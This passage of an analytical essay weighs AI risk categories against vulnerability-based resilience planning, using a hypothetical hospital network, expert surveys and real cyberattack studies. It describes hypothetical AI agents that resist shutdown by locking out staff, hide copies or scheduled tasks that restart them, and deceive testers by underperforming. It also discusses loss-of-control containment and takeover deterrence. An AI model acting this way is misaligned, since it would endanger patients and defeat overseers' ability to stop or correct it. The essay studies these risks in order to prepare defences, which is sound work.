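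The charge is therefore at least partly misdirected. Dropping the terms "misuse", "accident" and "misalignment" would barely change these frameworks, and they would still leave out most of what disaster researchers study. The frameworks all start with the hazard, and sorting hazards by cause is only one way of doing that.

### Pledges and grants

Bengio and colleagues also collected figures on resilience funding as of February 2026. They use "resilience" broadly, to include some measures that reduce the hazard.

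| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience | Pledged |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity | Committed |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects | Announced |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Work such as marking AI-generated media and educating people about risks | Fund set up |
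| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects to safeguard systems that society relies on | Awarded, in grants of up to £200,000 |

The UK grants are the only entry that Bengio and colleagues describe as awarded. The $25 billion is a pledge that also covers other causes, so counting it all as resilience spending would be misleading. The other dollar amounts add up to $62 million. Private investors put over 500 times as much, $33.9 billion, into generative AI in 2024. OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years.

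Resilience spending looks tiny beside investment in data centres, but that comparison doesn't show whether the three categories draw money away from protecting people and towards controlling hazards. Testing that would mean comparing resilience spending with spending on hazard control, such as alignment research and safeguards against misuse. The resilience total also leaves out most of the money that hospitals, power companies and emergency services spend on preparing for crises in general. A hospital's new generator, for example, would help in a power cut caused by AI, but nobody would record it as spending on AI resilience.

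Later in 2026, researchers found gaps in preparation as well as funding. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and emergency response also had clear gaps. A country that keeps its plans secret would look less prepared than it is, although arrangements for sharing near misses are of little use if other organisations don't know about them.

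Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) reach a similar conclusion about American infrastructure in *Load-Bearing*. They argue that power, transport and communications companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to depend on. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern starting with AI, and they want operators to build in resilience now, before it becomes too expensive to change course.

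Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling for a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models and restricting access to them would not be enough. They call resilience "the most neglected component today", but they have a stake in this judgement because the piece announces their new research organisation, STABL, which plans to work on resilience.

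They think the neglect comes from too few people taking both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects seriously, not from sorting risks by cause. Some people, including critics of the industry who focus on slowing AI down, expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make the technology fit them. People could hold either view whichever taxonomy they use.

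Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations to change more slowly than AI does. If they are right, hospitals will be slow to prepare too. That is a reason to start early but also to want more time, and they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide some.

### Why nobody pays

The shortage of money has a simpler explanation. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each person or company has reason to invest too little. For example, suppose a shared system for reporting AI failures would cost $5 million and save each of 1,000 hospitals $10,000. Together they would save $10 million, but no single hospital would pay for the system. This would be true however people sorted AI risks. The same underinvestment happens where nobody uses the AI categories, as with Bangladesh's neglected embankments.

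But diffuse benefits can't be the whole explanation, because the benefits of hazard control are diffuse too. A developer that holds back a dangerous capability loses business to its rivals, while everyone shares the extra safety. Hazard control might still get more attention partly because there are only a few leading developers. A government can name, regulate and embarrass them more easily than it can thousands of hospitals.

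Some protection also mainly benefits whoever buys it, as when a hospital buys spare computers. A hospital that doesn't buy them may be short of money or may underestimate the danger, and here the categories could do some harm by making it harder to see that one purchase covers all three kinds of risk. A good test would compare funders who have similar incentives but use different taxonomies. Without that comparison, diffuse benefits seem to be the more important cause of underfunding, though the categories may make it somewhat worse.

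Even if resilience is underfunded, the next dollar might not do more good there. Neglected fields often contain cheap opportunities, but people sometimes neglect a field because good projects are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues report little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from hazards too large to prepare for would also reject this part of the criticism, however little money resilience gets.

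### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The largest recent attempt to prioritize AI risks used a much longer list than misuse, accident and misalignment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks taken from Slattery and colleagues' repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

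Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity and the category each fits best.

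| Risk | Nearest category | Average severity without new precautions | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Any of the three | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural risk | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
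| False or misleading information | Mostly accident | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order means little, because the averages differ by at most 0.05. But two structural risks are in the top five, and we might expect such risks to rank much lower if thinking in terms of misuse, accident and misalignment had narrowed the experts' view. Misalignment is not in the top five, although the experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions. The ranking is only weak evidence that the three categories don't distort priorities, because the experts worked from a list that already included structural risks and might not have thought of them unprompted.

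The ranking also depended on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, but it came twentieth when risks were ranked by severity. The severity scale may not have fully captured what worried people about it. Growing dependence makes other failures more harmful, so it may look fairly mild when rated separately.

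The experts probably overestimated the risks. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

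The survey also doesn't show where additional money should go. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short, so one expert may have imagined better safeguards in models while another imagined better-prepared hospitals. The fall from 21.5% to 12% could come from either kind of precaution.

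### What merging the categories would hide

Defenders of the categories can argue that different risks need different tests. The EU code requires people who test a model for dangerous abilities to be at least as good at drawing them out as the criminals they are worried about. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly. The first task requires thinking like an attacker, and the second requires understanding how a model might behave differently when it is being watched. A single test of "AI failure" could easily miss one of these risks.

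The law also treats the causes differently. A person who uses an AI system to poison a water supply has committed a crime, and a court would consider what they intended. If the water company's AI system added too much chlorine by mistake, the court would focus more on whether the developer and the company had taken reasonable care. The residents need clean water quickly in either case, but a government that only restored the water supply would let the poisoner or the careless company carry on.

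The most serious danger in merging the categories is that misalignment could go unnoticed among more familiar problems. Suppose an AI agent locks staff out of a hospital's computers because they were about to stop it. The hospital switches to its spare machines, treats its patients and records a two-hour outage. The hospital would consider this a success, and the better prepared it is, the more easily it could miss the warning. But the same model may be running in 500 other hospitals, and its developer needs to know that it resisted being stopped. If the record contains only the outage, the developer may never find out.

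Misalignment would also rank low on any list based on past losses. Saeri and colleagues found sharper disagreement about risks with no historical rates, such as misalignment, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime. A planner with one budget for all AI failures would tend to spend it on the common ones. Because the EU code names loss of control separately, a developer who signs has to assess it even if it has never happened.

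Controlling the hazard with a safeguard in the model can also reduce several risks at once, because the same model might help someone write malware, spread false information and design a weapon. Saeri and colleagues add that people downstream of the developer would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. The hospital group in the earlier example would overlook a cost-effective measure if it considered one cause at a time, but a government that considered only hospitals could overlook one that the developer could take.

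### Who carries the burden

Starting from vulnerability could distort priorities in the opposite direction. If we describe a harm by the weakness of the people it affects, we can easily end up telling them to fix the weakness. When a teenager believes a chatbot's bad advice, for example, we might conclude that the teenager needed a course in media literacy and overlook the responsibility of the company that trained the chatbot.

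On a scale from 1 to 5, the Delphi experts gave AI users and the public affected by AI median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. But for most risks, they rated the affected public's responsibility at only 2 or 3. The highest responsibility ratings, 4 or 5, went mainly to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert, quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

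This gap is normal in other industries. Passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues argue that enforced standards and liability make manufacturers take passengers' safety seriously, and that AI has few comparable rules.

Without such rules, better protection could simply let developers become careless. Take the hospital from the previous section, whose yearly risk of a stoppage was 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. Suppose it pays for spare computers and halves the last figure, its vulnerability, and the developer, seeing that hospitals are better prepared, cuts its testing until the hazard is twice as likely:

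0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

The risk is 4% again, but the hospital is now paying for it and the developer is saving money. This case is hypothetical, and a developer might not respond that way. But Saeri and colleagues think competition gives developers a reason to spend too little on safety, and having an excuse to do so could make the problem worse.

The pressure and release model does not support blaming victims, because using it properly means asking why a hospital had no backup and who benefited from that. Victim-blaming becomes a danger when people borrow the word "vulnerable" but leave out the chain of causes behind it.

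Who should act is a separate question from who should pay. Only the hospital can train its night staff to work without AI, but a law could make the developer pay for some of the training. Bengio and colleagues mention liability and insurance as ways to decide who pays for harm. The Delphi ratings can't settle this, because the experts gave a single rating for responsibility that covered who could deal with a risk, who ought to and who had helped cause it.

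The word "vulnerable" can also hide differences between those it describes. If a hospital dismissed its night staff because an AI tool was cheaper, both the hospital and its patients are vulnerable, but the hospital helped create the problem. It could have kept the staff or refused to buy the tool unless the supplier paid for a backup, while a patient in an ambulance can do neither.

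## What planning around vulnerability would change

Suppose five hospitals in a rural region share one computer network, and AI agents allocate their beds, order their drugs and maintain their computers. One morning, patient records, phones and scans all become unavailable at once. A criminal may have used AI to break in and encrypt the servers. The maintenance agent may have deleted by mistake the settings that let the computers communicate. Or that agent may have developed an aim of its own, such as staying in operation, and locked out the staff who were about to replace it.

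At five past six, ambulances are still arriving and nobody knows which of these happened. A plan that depended on knowing would be useless in the first hours, so planners who start from vulnerability would first write the part that works without knowing what happened, and then work out which later decisions require that knowledge.

### What works whatever the cause

Five measures belong in the plan in all three cases: manual procedures, separated networks, offline backups, patient transfer and mutual aid, in which hospitals agree in advance to lend one another staff, equipment and beds. The evidence on them comes from ordinary cyberattacks and one faulty software update, not from AI failures.

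Manual procedures let a hospital treat patients without its computers. *When all computers shut down* describes a cyberattack on one general hospital, where staff wrote medical orders by hand and reported blood results on paper. The hospital stopped every procedure that was not life-saving. It also postponed elective surgery until it was sure the ventilators, intensive-care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged.

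But paper forms would not be enough. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases from around the world, lists failures that few people would anticipate. At Dax hospital in France, staff lost the digital records of which instruments were sterile, so surgeons had to cancel operations. On social media, hospital workers described broken pagers and door locks, failed laboratory fridges, and patients whom staff could not find because the bed-monitoring system was down. Hospitals could use these posts as a good checklist for drills, though they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

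Staff also need a backup way to communicate. When one South African hospital system lost its communications, clinicians turned to Gmail and social media, which broke data protection rules. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* recommends several layers of communication, because an attack can disable the wireless network along with the records. A set of charged radios would be a cheap extra layer.

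Separated networks limit how far a failure spreads and how much the hospital has to switch off to stop it. In October 2020 an employee of an American hospital group opened an email from a genuine organisation that attackers had compromised, and malware then encrypted more than 1,300 servers. The IT team quickly cut all network access, according to *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, and the hospital lost the use of its records, scans, phones and email. With better separation, a team might cut off the infected part and keep the phones. Separation would also contain a faulty or misaligned agent, unless the agent held the passwords to every part, as a maintenance agent easily might.

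Offline backups are copies that neither a criminal nor an agent can reach through the network. They shorten an outage, but probably not to a few hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful attack, and that the average cost is $10 million. The University of New Mexico's hospitals were working again within two days, so a plan based on their recovery would be optimistic.

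Mutual aid and patient transfers shift the burden to neighbouring hospitals, so those hospitals need a plan too. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the university told people not to come to its main hospital. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that while ransomware disabled four hospitals, two unaffected emergency departments nearby had 35% more ambulance arrivals. Their median waiting time rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. Ambulance arrivals returned to normal afterwards, which suggests that the attack caused the increase. Several other measures did not return to normal, so either the disruption lasted or something else contributed.

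Neighbours can help only if their own systems still work. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found interruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, and the method detects lost services rather than harm to patients. Still, the failure was unintentional and reached far more hospitals than most attacks do. If our five hospitals and their neighbours all rent the same AI agent, they could all need help at the same time. For this part of the plan, the number of hospitals that share a supplier matters more than whether the supplier's failure would be malicious.

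### Where the cause matters again

Once patients are safe, the three plans diverge.

| Decision | A criminal used AI | An agent made an error | An agent pursued its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Find the attacker and the way in | Find the faulty action and who allowed it | Find which model it was and how it came to have the aim |
| Legal response | Call the police and decide whether to refuse a ransom | Establish whether the supplier and hospital took reasonable care | Do the same, and warn the developer and its other customers at once |
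| Does the threat adapt? | Yes, the attacker may return by another route | No, though the error may recur | Possibly, if the agent or a copy is still running |
| AI tools in the recovery | Use them after checking for tampering | Use them if they do not share the fault | Avoid any that run on the same model |
| Reconnection | After closing the way in | After correcting and testing the settings | After making sure no copy can restart |

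Reconnecting is the most dangerous decision to get wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which makes sure it cannot start again. If people lift containment without neutralising the threat, the system can operate freely again. In a hypothetical example, a capable agent hides copies of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the agent when the emergency seems to be over. Our maintenance agent would need far less skill to leave behind a scheduled task that reinstalls it overnight.

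The same worry applies to backups. If the agent deleted some settings by mistake on Monday, the hospital can restore them from Sunday's backup. But if the agent had spent weeks preparing to resist replacement, or a criminal had spent weeks tampering with the system, Sunday's backup may contain those changes, and the hospital would need an older copy.

Hospitals already know how to check work that might be wrong. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes how one institution, after an attack, built a temporary system for planning radiation treatment. Once physicists had restored and tested the original system, they used it to recheck the doses from the temporary one. Because the temporary system took time to build, fewer than ten patients had to wait two weeks to start treatment. After an incident with a misaligned agent, staff would similarly have to check everything it had worked on, including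 drug orders, and that could take much longer.

Before wiping any machine, the IT team can copy its logs to a device that no agent can reach. This inexpensive step lets the hospital recover quickly without destroying the evidence that its agent resisted being stopped, so staff can still investigate the cause. Until somebody has read the logs, the team can reconnect systems in stages, starting with those the agent could not have altered.

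### Where people can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a systematic way to find measures like these. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. People can step in before each stage. The table applies the scheme to the hospital network.

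| Step in before | Type of measure | A criminal used AI | An agent made an error | An agent pursued its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Change what the AI can do | Train models to refuse to help with break-ins | Train the agent on realistic hospital networks | Improve oversight during training |
| Diffusion | Change who gets it | Restrict access to models that are good at hacking | Release it to a few hospitals first | Hold it back until it passes tests for resisting shutdown |
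| Use | Avoidance | Make prosecution a credible threat | Keep agents off live clinical systems | Keep agents off live clinical systems |
| Initial harm | Defence | Repair weaknesses and detect intruders | Have a person approve major changes | Have a person approve major changes, and watch for attempts to get round this |
| Impact | Remedy | Paper, backups, transfer | Paper, backups, transfer | Paper, backups, transfer |

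Measures taken before development and diffusion are hazard control. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three types adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. The cause matters a great deal for the measures at the top of the table and hardly at all for those at the bottom. It matters again only when the hospital reconnects, investigates and goes to court.

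They want more adaptation mainly because controlling hazards gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can watch three companies closely, but it would struggle to watch thousands, and most people would not want monitoring on that scale.

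More recent figures suggest how long hazard control can delay a threat. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best restricted ones. If a developer withholds a model that is good at hacking, our hospitals may therefore have less than a year before criminals can download something similar. That is enough time to run drills and buy radios, but probably not enough to rebuild a network.

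Bernardi and colleagues still begin with a threat model, a description of one particular path to harm. But they say that the analyst can start with any stage of the path and then fill in the others. A planner concerned with vulnerability can start with an impact, such as "emergency care stops", and work backwards to everything that could cause it. The scheme is good for generating ideas, but it does not rank them, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about whether their example measures are worthwhile.

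### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The International AI Safety Report sorts measures by when they help instead. Bengio and colleagues give resilience four functions, which in our region might look like this:

- **Resist:** reduce the chance or severity of a shock beforehand, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login.
- **Absorb:** keep critical functions going during the shock, by isolating the affected network and switching to paper.
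- **Recover:** restore normal service, by rebuilding the servers from offline backups without paying a ransom.
- **Adapt:** become less vulnerable to the next shock, for example by reporting the incident and changing the rules on what agents may do.

One measure can serve several functions, so the scheme is more useful for spotting gaps than for sorting measures. For example, planners checking the "absorb" function might find that a hospital has excellent login security and good backups but no way of treating a stroke patient in the hours between a break-in and the restoration of its systems.

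Recovery in one place can also depend on recovery elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but airline employees could not get to work because roads and railways were still disrupted. Similarly, a hospital with working computers might be unable to operate if the company that delivers its blood uses the same failed agent.

Recovering and adapting can conflict. The quickest way to recover is to put everything back as it was, including the weakness that caused the outage. If the agent held every password before the outage, a full restoration gives them all back to it. A hospital that wants to adapt has to accept a slower return to normal, or set a date for the harder changes before everyone loses interest.

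### Measuring preparedness, and the trial on Australia

None of this shows whether a country is well prepared. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring preparedness with three groups of indicators. They measure the ability to cope separately from vulnerability, though they accept that the two can overlap. They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-enabled chemical or biological attacks.

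| Group | What it covers | Examples from Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries; 97% of people online |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding just after a shock | A national cyber centre that takes calls around the clock; 1.8 million software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub |
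| Adaptive capacity | Policies that improve safety over the longer term | 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024; no rule that sellers must screen orders for synthetic DNA |

Some of the indicators are weak. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of GitHub developers as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most developers have never defended systems such as a hospital's against cyberattacks. One entry on chemical and biological defence is a grade of B-, apparently assigned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

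The largest difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an ideal level of preparedness or collected comparable figures from other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, which don't solve this problem because a country can rank fifth in the world while all the others are badly prepared. One global index puts Australia in its top cybersecurity tier, "role-modelling", although only 15% of Australian government bodies met the country's own standard. They therefore did not give Australia an overall score, but they suggested a few improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and more training.

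A baseline would not make the indicators valid. General vulnerability indices predicted losses poorly after Hurricane Sandy, and nobody has been able to test this framework against an AI disaster. Our hospitals can avoid part of the problem by directly measuring what they care about. They could disconnect a ward's computers for a day, with extra staff on hand, and see what staff can no longer do. They could also set their own baseline, such as three days of safe emergency care without the network.

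The trial also shows how easily planners can return to sorting risks by cause. Both risks it covers are misuse, because Gandhi and colleagues took them from existing safety frameworks and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. They considered loss of control but decided the definitions were not yet good enough. Yet their example of Australia's dependence on foreign technology is the CrowdStrike outage, an accident that cost the country more than A$1 billion.

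The cause also affects how people should use the results. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could set stricter safeguards where a country is poorly prepared. That makes sense for accidents, because a faulty agent mostly does harm where someone has installed it. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal in a well-prepared country can use a loosely guarded model to attack a hospital in a badly prepared one. For misuse, a developer would have to base its safeguards on the least prepared country.

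### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

In the worst version of our case, the agent has spread beyond the hospitals and the authorities consider shutting down data centres, networks or even the power supply. Gruetzemacher discusses emergencies like this, in which nobody controls the AI systems any more. In some of them people could regain control only through extreme sacrifices, and in others they could not regain it at all.

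For the extremely costly cases, the response depends on the cause. If control slips away by accident, for example because many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Against a system that is resisting control, officials would instead take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that the system was no longer a threat. (Gruetzemacher's "accidental" is broader than usual, and includes a slow slide into dependence that many people would call structural.)

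The most severe step is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that governments should prepare for the harm the shutdown itself would do. Priorities include food supplies, medicines and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect it to be survivable.

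A small calculation shows how preparation changes the decision. Suppose our region's agent may be resisting control. If it is, leaving it connected would cost 50 lives. Disconnecting everything would prevent those deaths but cost 20 lives, because the wards cannot work safely without computers. If p is the probability that the agent really is resisting, disconnecting saves lives on average when:

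50p > 20, or p > 40%

If drills and backups reduce the deaths caused by disconnecting to 5, officials should disconnect once p passes 10%. They can then act on much weaker evidence, which matters because solid evidence may come too late. The drawback is more false alarms. When p is right at 10%, nine out of ten disconnections would be unnecessary, and each would still cause deaths.

Preparation also determines whether a circuit breaker is safe. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breakers fail. That rule is sensible for a trading program, but it is safe for an intensive-care unit only if the unit can run while disconnected.

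For the impossible cases, the aim is to keep people physically able to regain control. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment humans control, and power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override. Gruetzemacher thinks such measures might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, by making success less certain. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighs its chances, and it is speculative even then.

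Gruetzemacher presents resilience as more politically realistic than slowing AI development. This may be true, but Gruetzemacher says that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The proposal also leaves out how to detect a loss of control and how to tell an accident from an adversary during an incident, which our IT team doesn't know at five past six.

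The Singapore Consensus covers some of this. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 edition, which follows a meeting in Singapore in May. It makes societal resilience a fourth area of AI safety research, alongside assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that prevention is not enough because misuse and malfunctions have grown.

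On incident response, they recommend that companies and countries share reports of AI incidents, much as competing aircraft makers pool data on crashes. Some reporting has begun. For example, developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A shared system could help our region quickly if it showed that the same agent had locked out staff at two other hospitals that week. For that to work, reports would have to include the suspected cause as well as the length of the outage.

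Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also point out that resilience improves with practice but there are few chances to practise it, so people should learn as much as they can from today's smaller incidents. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, more research will not help much unless someone also gives hospitals and developers a reason to use what is already known.

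### Who would act, and what they would pay for first

Starting from vulnerability would change who is in the room when the region makes its plan.

| Starting point | Who acts first | What they measure | What they fund first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developers, police and security teams | How much a model helps attackers, and how many attacks succeed | Safeguards against malicious users, and tools to detect intruders |
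| Accident | The agent's supplier and the hospitals' IT staff | How often the agent makes errors, and how serious they are | Testing and gradual updates |
| Misalignment | The developer's safety researchers | Whether the agent deceives testers or resists being stopped | Better oversight and monitoring of the agent |
| Vulnerability | Nurses, doctors, ambulance services and the regional health authority | How long each ward can work safely without its network, and how many patients the neighbours can take | A drill, and then whatever it shows is missing |

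A drill is a good first step because it is fairly cheap and shows what else to buy. One hospital may discover that its doors won't open without the network, and another may find that its only copy of the patient list is on the server. The next priorities would probably be offline backups and separate communications, since they help in all three cases. Rebuilding the network in separate parts may do more good in the end, but it costs more and takes longer.

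The health authority would also have to pay for things no single hospital would buy, such as spare beds at neighbouring hospitals. National governments would look at the systems every region depends on, including power and medical supplies. Bernardi and colleagues suggest funding organisations to "red-team" society, which means looking for its weak points before an attack or failure exposes them.

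None of these people could fix the agent, so the first three rows still need their own budgets. The health authority can connect the two kinds of work through its contracts, by refusing to buy an agent unless the supplier agrees to hand over logs after an incident, warn other customers, and help pay for the yearly drill.

### When protection backfires

Some defensive tools also help attackers, most clearly AI that finds flaws in software. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But Bengio and colleagues warn that criminals can use the same ability, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have since increased the number of real flaws that people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

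Finding a flaw makes a hospital safer only if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it. A large technology company may fix it in a day, but a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve the update, and in the meantime attackers can learn from the update where the flaw was. Paper forms, radios and disconnected backups do not have this problem, which is another reason to buy them early. Persistent attackers will still find some way in, so a hospital also needs to be able to keep operating after an attack.

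Protection can also make people more willing to depend on AI, much as a levee encourages building on a flood plain. Suppose our hospitals buy a second AI system to allocate beds if the first fails, and managers then feel safe enough to dismiss the night staff who used to do it by hand. If both systems run on the same model, one fault can disable both, and the hospitals are worse off than when they had one system and people who could replace it. A yearly drill without either system would reveal this, but it would help only if managers report the result and have to act on it. They could agree in advance to keep the night staff until every ward can meet the three-day standard without them.

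Little evidence exists so far on how well any of these measures would work against AI failures. The hospital studies mostly describe what went wrong in a single event or count the services that failed, without comparing prepared hospitals with unprepared ones. To help fill that gap, a health authority that cannot run drills at every hospital at once could choose by lottery which ones go first. When a shared system next fails, whatever the cause, researchers could compare waiting times, transfers and deaths between hospitals that had run drills and those that had not.
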